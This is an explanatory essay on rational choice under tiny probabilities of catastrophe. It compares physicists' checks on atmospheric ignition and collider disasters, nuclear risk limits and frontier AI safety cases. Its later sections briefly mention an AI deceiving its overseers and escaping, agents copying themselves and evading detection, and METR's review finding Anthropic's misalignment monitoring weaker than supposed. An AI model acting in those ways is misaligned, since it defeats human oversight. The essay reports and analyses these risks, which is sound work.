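Every response has serious drawbacks, so most people should be unsure which is right. But the standard way to handle that uncertainty favours fanaticism. Suppose you are 99% confident in a theory that limits value and 1% confident in one that doesn't. If you average their verdicts by credence, the first theory's contribution is capped, so the second's, which can grow without limit, outweighs it when the prize is large enough. Beckstead and Thomas prove a general version of this under standard assumptions, including that you rank one option at least as high as another if every theory you find credible does.

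*Expected Choiceworthiness and Fanaticism* (Baker, 2024) examines possible ways to keep an unlikely theory from dominating a decision, including limits on value, risk aversion, and rescaling the theories so that none outweighs the others merely because its numbers are larger. Another possibility is to act only on the theory you find most credible. You would then ignore a theory with 49% of your credence if another had 51%, so a small difference in probability can also matter a great deal under this approach.

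*Formal Decision Theory Is an Optional Tool* (2024), a blog post by the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel, replies to Beckstead and Thomas that decision theory is a tool that breaks when values are huge, and that we can put it aside when it leads to paradox, as people did for most of history. This is a sensible attitude to the devil's 50,000th trade, but it helps less with real disputes because it doesn't specify how large a value has to be before the tool breaks. An advocate of AI safety and a critic could each put the theory aside when they disliked its answer.

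### Ten per cent, one in a million and 10<sup>−20</sup>

Suppose you can either save one life for certain or try to secure 10<sup>52</sup> future lives. How much these disputes matter depends on the probability that your attempt makes the difference.

| Rule | 10% | One in a million | 10<sup>−20</sup> |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected value, with no limit on value | gamble | gamble | gamble |
| Utility limited to the equivalent of ten billion lives | gamble | gamble | save one life |
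| Ignore anything below 1 in 100,000 | gamble | save one life | save one life |
| Ignore anything below one in ten billion | gamble | gamble | save one life |
| Stochastic dominance, with uncertainty covering a billion lives | gamble | gamble | either |
| Stochastic dominance, with uncertainty covering 10<sup>25</sup> lives | gamble | gamble | gamble |

At 10%, all the rules agree, so none of them justifies dismissing a measure that has a 10% chance of preventing extinction. At one in a million, only the higher of the two cut-offs changes the decision, and people who adopted it would also have to ignore many risks they now insure against. At 10<sup>−20</sup>, the decision depends on which rule you choose. The leverage penalty isn't in the table because it changes the probability you start with. If you have already applied it and still arrive at 10%, it gives you no further reason to hesitate.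 If you chose 10<sup>−20</sup> merely because it seemed cautiously small, the penalty would have you start at 10<sup>−52</sup> instead.

Whether it is rational to ignore a small probability also depends on how much good the certain alternative would do. The student choosing a career valued a career in AI safety as equal to saving 3,400 lives through donations, which implied a 1 in 26 million chance of making the difference. If utility is limited to the equivalent of ten billion lives, that chance is worth at most about 385 lives, so donating would be better. Stochastic dominance would permit either choice, because the chance is below the threshold at which it would require the AI safety career. That threshold rises in proportion to the number of lives the alternative saves, and for 3,400 lives it is a few in a million. If the chance of making the difference were 1 in 20,000, both bounded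 utility and stochastic dominance would favour the career.

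## What standards are used in practice for unlikely disasters?

Scientists and regulators have had to make decisions about unlikely disasters without first agreeing on a theory of rational choice. At least twice, physicists have relied mainly on calculations to judge whether an experiment of theirs could destroy the world. Regulators of more familiar dangers, such as nuclear accidents, set numerical limits. Both methods are hard to apply to AI.

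### Could an atomic bomb ignite the air?

In 1942, the physicist Edward Teller asked a small group at Berkeley whether an atomic bomb could set the atmosphere on fire. Air is mostly nitrogen. If a bomb made it hot enough, nitrogen nuclei might fuse and release energy, which would heat the air around them and spread the reaction across the planet.

Hans Bethe, who went on to lead the bomb project's theoretical division, recalls in an interview in Horgan's *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth* that he worked on the problem and found such a reaction "incredibly unlikely". Robert Oppenheimer had meanwhile taken the question to his superior, Arthur Compton. *Manhattan Project astrophysics* (Wiescher and Langanke, 2024) reports that the two men decided only further experiments could confirm that the air was safe. But when the first bomb exploded in the Trinity test of July 1945, nobody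 had yet measured how readily nitrogen nuclei fuse.

Teller, Emil Konopinski and Cloyd Marvin wrote up a fuller calculation in 1946. It compares the energy fusion would add to the hot air with the energy the air would lose as radiation. The reaction can spread only if the gain is larger than the loss. Where they lacked data, they assumed the worst, for example that nitrogen nuclei fuse about as often as their size allows. The losses still exceeded the gains at every temperature. The ratio of losses to gains, which they called the safety factor, fell to about 1.6 at the highest temperatures. That margin is small, but heating enough air to such a temperature would have taken over a million times the energy of the Trinity bomb.

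The report made an exception to its conclusion for weapons that "greatly exceed the bombs now under consideration", and Teller was already planning some. Wiescher and Langanke write that the estimated safety margin shrank as the bombs grew, and that physicists built an accelerator at Oak Ridge in the early 1950s to measure the reactions. Fusion turned out to be less likely than the 1946 report had assumed.

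It is unclear whether anyone had settled on an acceptable risk of igniting the atmosphere before the first atomic bomb test. Compton described a limit to the writer Pearl Buck in 1959. Diario Las Américas' *La lección que la inteligencia artificial no quiere aprender* gives it as three in a million, while Horgan gives it as one in three million. With about 2.3 billion people alive in 1945, a risk of three in a million would have meant about 7,000 expected deaths. Bethe later said that Buck had completely misunderstood Compton and that there was "no chance whatever" of igniting the atmosphere.

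The calculation compares two rates and doesn't produce a probability. Any probability has to come from doubt about the calculation. Safety arguments do sometimes contain mistakes, so "no chance whatever" was too strong before anyone had measured the reactions. Jason Matheny, then director of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), went further, complaining in a message quoted by CSET that physicists did the calculations only after Trinity. Bethe's account contradicts this, but the 1946 report and the Oak Ridge measurements did come afterwards, and outsiders couldn't check the wartime work because it was secret.

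### Strangelets and black holes

In 1999, shortly before the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC) on Long Island started up, someone wrote to a magazine to ask whether it might create a black hole. The physicist Frank Wilczek answered that this wasn't credible, but he raised the possibility of strangelets, hypothetical lumps of matter that might convert the ordinary matter around them into more strangelets. The legal scholar Eric Johnson observes in *The Black Hole Case* (2009) that this attempt to calm fears about black holes seems to have started the fear of strangelets.

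The laboratory's director asked Wilczek and three other physicists to investigate. Their report, *Review of Speculative "Disaster Scenarios" at RHIC* (Busza, Jaffe and colleagues, 1999), considered black holes, strangelets and a collapse of empty space into a state of lower energy. It concluded that well-established physics "firmly excluded" all of them.

For strangelets, there were two kinds of argument. One was theoretical. Adrian Kent's *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes* lists five conditions that must all hold before a strangelet can destroy the Earth:

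- Strange matter is stable.
- Some negatively charged strangelets are stable too. (Atomic nuclei are positively charged, so they would repel a positive strangelet.)
- The collider can make them.
- They survive the collisions that slow them down.
- They then fuse with nuclei in a runaway reaction.

Kent accepts that physicists generally found the case against the first three convincing.

The other argument, based on observation, was that cosmic rays have been striking the Moon for billions of years without destroying it. The Moon's survival is better evidence than the Earth's, because if the Earth had been destroyed, nobody would be here to observe it. But a collider could produce strangelets that are almost at rest, while a cosmic ray would produce fast ones, which might break up before they did any damage. The Moon's survival is therefore reassuring only if dangerous strangelets could also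 survive being slowed down.

Kent (2000), in *Problems with empirical bounds for strangelet production at RHIC*, reports that after such criticism Busza and colleagues acknowledged that strangelets with particularly unfortunate properties would invalidate every bound based on observation, and said they were not trying to say how much risk was acceptable. Dar and colleagues concluded in *Will relativistic heavy-ion colliders destroy our planet?* that the experiments were safe "beyond reasonable doubt", though they admitted that one can always invent a hypothesis to defeat such an argument.

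Physicists published bounds on the probability of a disaster, but nobody had decided how low a bound had to be. Kent complained about this gap, noting that a bound of 2 × 10<sup>−5</sup> allowed for 100,000 expected deaths. Counting future people too, he puts that figure at very roughly 10<sup>13</sup> lives. He also criticises the argument that an experiment is safe enough if its risk is no larger than that of a natural extinction. The criticism is sound, because the experiment's risk adds to the natural one, and people can choose not to run the experiment.

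According to Johnson's *Agencies and Science-Experiment Risk* (2016), advances in string theory later undermined the assumptions behind Wilczek's confident answer to the black hole question. By the time the more powerful Large Hadron Collider (LHC) was ready, physicists could no longer assume that it was unable to make a black hole.

The LHC Safety Assessment Group's *Review of the Safety of LHC Collisions* (2008) therefore added a second argument for safety. Any tiny black holes should evaporate before they reach the detector walls. Even if they don't, cosmic rays must have been making them too, since some strike with more energy than the LHC's collisions. Fast black holes might pass straight through the Earth, but very dense stars would stop them, and those stars still exist. This argument is stronger than the one from 1999 because it allows for the main theory being wrong.

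### The demand for a similar calculation about AI

The September 2026 commentary in Homeland Security News Wire uses the bomb as a model for AI. It acknowledges that private companies develop AI and that software spreads more easily than uranium, but argues that the scientists' discipline is relevant to any technology. The scientists took an alarming hypothesis seriously and investigated it until the evidence was good enough for the decision they had to make. The commentary calls for the same approach to a warning by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that within six to twelve months a swarm of AI agents could take over much of the internet.

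That warning is fairly easy to investigate, because researchers can measure how well AI agents break into computers, copy themselves and avoid detection. Extinction is much harder to investigate. PC Gamer reports that the physicist Max Tegmark wants companies to calculate a "Compton constant", the probability that people will lose control of a superintelligent AI. His own calculations gave 90%. Unlike Bethe, Tegmark can't look up the physics of each step, so his result depends on his assumptions about those steps.

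In the Diario Las Américas column, Mookie Tenembaum argues that AI will never have its own version of the 1946 report. Teller described a complete physical mechanism that others could test with pencil and paper. People who fear AI describe a sequence in which a machine becomes more capable, gains autonomy, deceives its overseers, gathers resources and escapes. Tenembaum says every step is debatable and none has a number attached. He fairly calls the 10% estimate from Anthropic's Evan Hubinger an informed researcher's opinion.

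But the lack of a calculation doesn't favour either side. People stopped worrying about the atmosphere because the calculation indicated safety, and sceptics about AI have no such result. Tenembaum tries to supply one by arguing that a machine, like a screwdriver, wants nothing and so can't set out to exterminate anyone. He expects accidents like the Castle Bravo test, where the designers misjudged one ingredient. Yet he accepts that a machine without desires can pursue a goal that a person gave it, so his argument leaves open how much damage it could do on the way.

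### How nuclear regulators set limits

A nuclear power station is also too complicated for a single equation. Engineers start with things that could go wrong, such as a burst pipe, and estimate how often each happens. They then work through what follows if each pump, valve and backup system works or fails. To estimate how often each type of accident happens, they multiply the starting frequency by the probabilities along each sequence, then add up the sequences that end in that accident. This resembles Carlsmith's method for AI, except that engineers have records of how often pumps fail.

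Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation publishes targets for accident risk in its *Safety Assessment Principles*. Each size of accident has a level that a new plant should at least meet and a much stricter objective. Between the two, the operator must keep reducing the risk until further measures would cost grossly more than they are worth. The targets below are for the total frequency of accidents that could give someone outside the site a particular dose of radiation. For comparison, people in Britain receive an average of about 2.7 millisieverts a year, mostly from natural sources.

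| Dose to a person off the site (millisieverts) | Level to meet | Objective |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 to 1 | once a year | once in 100 years |
| 1 to 10 | once in 10 years | once in 1,000 years |
| 10 to 100 | once in 100 years | once in 10,000 years |
| 100 to 1,000 | once in 1,000 years | once in 100,000 years |
| more than 1,000 | once in 10,000 years | once in a million years |

A separate target covers accidents that would eventually kill 100 people or more. The level to meet is once in 100,000 years, and the objective is once in ten million years.

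In the table, a dose ten times as large has to be ten times as rare. The product of frequency and dose stays about the same, as it would for someone who maximises expected value. Some regulators are stricter about large accidents. The Dutch guideline for plants that handle dangerous chemicals is that accidents killing *N* or more people should happen no more often than

10<sup>−3</sup> / *N*<sup>2</sup>

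times a year. That is once in 100,000 years for ten deaths and once in ten million for 100, so an accident ten times as deadly has to be a hundred times as rare.

One could try to extend such a scale to human extinction. Killing 8.3 billion people is 83 million times as bad as killing 100, even if future generations don't count. If the tolerated frequency falls in proportion, the British level of one in 100,000 becomes about one in eight trillion a year. The Dutch formula gives a yearly limit that starts with 22 zeros after the decimal point. No one could show that a new technology meets either standard, and the natural risk of extinction exceeds both, since a planet-killing asteroid is thousands of times more likely than even the British-based limit allows. It is sensible to require worse accidents to be rarer, but the actual limits come from industries in which the worst accident would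 leave almost everyone alive.

Nuclear limits can also be tested against experience. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission uses a benchmark of one case of severe core damage per 10,000 years of reactor operation. The world's power reactors have run for about 20,000 reactor-years, and at least five large ones have melted down (Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and three at Fukushima), or about one per 4,000 reactor-years. This record shows that an industry with good data can still have more accidents than its standards allow. It doesn't show that modern plants miss the benchmark, because the reactors were old and the three at Fukushima shared a single cause.

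### The precautionary principle

When nobody can calculate a frequency, governments often appeal to the precautionary principle. The best-known version, in the Rio Declaration of 1992, says that where there is a threat of serious or irreversible damage, a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against environmental harm. This only rejects uncertainty as an excuse for doing nothing, much as Scott Alexander does when he criticises people who treat an unknown risk as a low one. The declaration doesn't specify how likely the damage must be, and calling a measure cost-effective requires comparing its costs with its benefits.

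Stronger versions of the precautionary principle require whoever proposes an activity to prove that it is safe before going ahead. The main objection, which the legal scholar Cass Sunstein has pressed, is that precautions carry risks too. If the principle forbids anything that might cause serious harm, and banning an activity might also cause serious harm, then the principle forbids both the activity and the ban. People often miss this because they consider only one of the risks.

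In Japan, for example, all nuclear power stations stopped operating after the Fukushima accident in 2011. Fossil fuels replaced them, electricity became more expensive, and people used less heating. *Be Cautious with the Precautionary Principle* (Neidell, Uchida and Veronesi, 2019) estimated that the resulting deaths in cold weather outnumbered those from the accident.

One possible reply is to apply the strong principle only to catastrophes that nobody could recover from. This works well when the precaution does little harm. For example, postponing a particle collider for a year while physicists check the calculations delays some research but endangers hardly anyone. It works less well for AI, where a pause might give an advantage to a less careful developer or delay a medical treatment, and where a safety measure might backfire. If two actions could both lead to the worst outcome, people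 can't use a principle of avoiding that outcome to choose between them.

### Investigating a risk and acting on it

In *Big Bang, Low Bar*, the philosopher Huw Price puts forward a related idea, that the worse a disaster would be, the less likely it has to be before we take it seriously. The essay responds to a 2023 *Nature* editorial that urged people to stop talking about an AI doomsday and deal with the harms AI was already causing. Price objects that the journal dismissed the danger without the level of certainty that such high stakes require, but he doesn't try to show that the danger is real.

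Price points out that institutions already adjust their standards of proof to how bad a mistake would be. Emergency departments admit many people who turn out to be well, because missing a heart attack is much worse than using a bed unnecessarily. Criminal courts accept the opposite error, letting some guilty people go to avoid convicting innocent ones.

For AI, he suggests a very rough upper limit on acceptable risk based on the safety record of airliners, which he puts at about one serious accident in ten million flights. This limit is hard to apply as a standard because it isn't clear what the equivalent of a flight would be for AI. It could be a new model, a year or the entire development of the technology. A one in ten million chance of killing everyone would also mean 830 expected deaths, far more than the expected deaths from a single flight with the same chance of crashing.

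The slogan is about taking a risk seriously, and how low the bar should be depends on what taking it seriously involves. An action is worth its cost if

*p* × *s* × *L* > *C*,

where *p* is the probability of the disaster, *s* is the share of that probability the action would remove, *L* is the loss and *C* is the cost. Suppose we value each of 8.3 billion lives at $5,000, roughly what a good health charity spends to save one. The loss is then about $42 trillion. Consider two possible responses:

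- A research programme costs $10 million and would remove a tenth of the risk. It is worth funding if *p* is above about 1 in 400,000.
- A restriction on AI development costs $1 trillion and would remove half of the risk. It is worth imposing if *p* is above about 1 in 20.

The stakes are the same in both cases, but the probability threshold for justifying the restriction is about 20,000 times as high as the one for the research. Somebody who thinks the risk is one in 1,000 should support the research and oppose the restriction. Placing a higher value on each life lowers both thresholds by the same factor. Advocates go wrong when they use the argument for research to justify something much more expensive. Sceptics also go wrong when they treat a good argument against the restriction as an argument against the research.

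Rowe and Beard (2018), in *Probabilities, methodologies and the evidence base in existential risk assessments*, similarly distinguish how accurate a probability must be for different purposes. Calculating the costs and benefits of a measure requires a fairly accurate probability. Choosing which of two dangers to deal with first may only require knowing which is more likely, and raising awareness or justifying more research requires even less. They warn that an estimate made for one of these purposes is easy to misuse for another. For example, someone may later use a rough figure, published to draw attention to a problem, to calculate how much to spend on it.

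Rowe and Beard also discuss an estimate that puts the yearly probability of an accidental nuclear war between the United States and Russia at 0.001% to 7%. They think the high upper end is a reason to pay more attention, though policymakers may ignore so wide a range because they feel it means nobody knows anything. The upper end is a reason to investigate, since 7% a year would make war more likely than not within ten years. But the range doesn't show how much weight the upper end deserves, so it doesn't establish whether costly measures are justified.

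Investigation also takes resources, and people can imagine endless disasters. Price accepts that a low threshold for investigating invites Pascal's mugging. He proposes relying on the expertise of whoever raises the alarm, and adds that the probabilities people give for an AI disaster are far from tiny. Expertise was a good guide for the space shuttle *Challenger*, because the engineers who gave the warning had designed the part that failed. NASA's managers had aimed for a risk of disaster of 1 in 100,000, while engineers put it nearer 1 in 100. Over the programme, NASA lost two shuttles in 135 flights. AI researchers understand their systems less well than those engineers understood theirs, and they disagree with one another much more.

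### Belief, Plausibility and ignorance

A single probability doesn't show how much evidence supports it. In *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, Lohn (2026) proposes that experts report the evidence for a catastrophe, the evidence against it, and their ignorance as separate numbers.

Lohn explains the idea with a six-sided die. You have seen only three of its sides, one with a star and two blank. How likely is a star on the next roll?

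- Belief is the strength of the evidence in favour. One side out of six definitely has a star, so Belief is 1/6.
- Plausibility is what remains after you subtract the evidence against. Two sides are definitely blank, so Plausibility is 4/6.
- Ignorance is the gap between them, 3/6, for the three sides that you haven't seen.

If you had to give one probability, you might say 1/3, because a third of the sides you have seen have stars. In general, if *C* is the evidence for an outcome and *N* is the evidence against it, Lohn calculates the probability as

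*C* / (*C* + *N*).

This assumes that the hidden sides are like the visible ones. If each hidden side is instead equally likely to have a star or be blank, the probability is 5/12. The answer depends on what you assume about the hidden sides, and a reader who sees only "33%" can't tell which assumption you made.

Lohn considers the forecasters who were concerned about AI and gave a 25% probability of extinction by 2100. An expert who says 25% might mean that the evidence is complete and a quarter of it supports catastrophe. Belief and Plausibility are both 0.25 in that case, and ignorance is zero. Or the expert might have almost no evidence, with 0.001 in favour, 0.003 against and 0.996 ignorance. The formula still gives 25%, but Belief is 0.001 and Plausibility is 0.997. Further research would be of little use in the first case but very valuable in the second, because it could move the estimate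 almost anywhere.

Lohn shows that the sceptical and concerned forecasters, whose probabilities differed by a factor of 250, could even have the same Belief. Both groups might put the evidence for catastrophe at 0.0005. They would then disagree only about the evidence against it, which the sceptics might put at 0.4995 and the concerned group at 0.0015. Nobody has asked the forecasters for these figures, so this is only a possibility, and Lohn thinks their Beliefs probably did differ.

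Suppose one expert is 15% confident of a catastrophe and another is 20% confident. If the remaining 85% and 80% represent ignorance, their combined Belief is 32%. If they represent evidence against a catastrophe, a standard rule for combining the two answers gives 4.2%. Lohn calls such large differences between techniques an important shortcoming of the method, and accepts that experts who give Beliefs are still trying to "quantify the unknowable".

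High Plausibility is also very easy to achieve. A disaster that somebody invented this morning has a Plausibility close to 1, because nobody has had time to collect evidence against it. Lohn suggests that large Plausibility numbers may motivate more aggressive policies on AI. That would be a mistake if the numbers were large only because of ignorance, and multiplying Plausibility by the stakes would make decisions vulnerable to Pascal's mugging again. Lohn's practical advice is better than this arithmetic, because it has policymakers keep asking for probabilities but also ask how strong the evidence is on each side.

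### What AI companies now have to show

Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, discuss whether AI should have limits like those for nuclear power. A risk threshold might say that a new model must not raise the probability of a certain amount of damage from cybercrime by more than a stated number of percentage points. This would address the danger directly, but nobody can yet estimate such probabilities reliably. They therefore recommend that companies use risk thresholds to help set *capability* thresholds, such as the ability to help a novice make a biological weapon, and base most decisions on the capability thresholds. Testing what a model can do is much easier than estimating how many people it will kill.

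Government rules take a similar approach. The European Union's 2025 code of practice for general-purpose AI asks companies to define levels of risk by what a model can do, and makes numerical estimates of risk optional. A California law from the same year defines a catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material" risk that a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage, but it doesn't attach a probability to those words. Britain's nuclear regulator, by contrast, specifies how often an accident of a given size may happen.

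Companies have also begun to write safety cases, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. British law has required them for offshore oil platforms since the inquiry into the Piper Alpha fire, which killed 167 people in 1988. In *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026), OpenAI says it has introduced safety cases and requires a review at each stage as a model moves from research to staff use to release. Unlike stating a bare P(doom), writing a safety case requires a company to explain its reasoning. But the case can still be wrong, and a company that wants to release a model has an incentive to find it convincing.

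Outside review is one remedy. In October 2026, METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, published its review of Anthropic's claim that, as of July, the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in its models was low. METR's best guess was that the claim was right, but it attributed the low risk mostly to the models' limited capabilities, and less to Anthropic's safeguards or its success in training the models to behave well. It called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and wasn't confident that the company's methods would have detected a higher risk. After seeing examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version, METR also thought that the company's monitoring was weaker than outsiders would suppose.

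METR could agree with the conclusion and still reject much of the argument for it. It also had access to unpublished evidence, whereas outsiders had no such access before the Trinity test. But "low" has no agreed numerical meaning here, so the review can't show whether the risk is below any particular limit. And if the models are safe mainly because they aren't capable enough to cause a catastrophe, the argument weakens with each more capable model, just as the 1946 calculation became less reassuring with each larger bomb.
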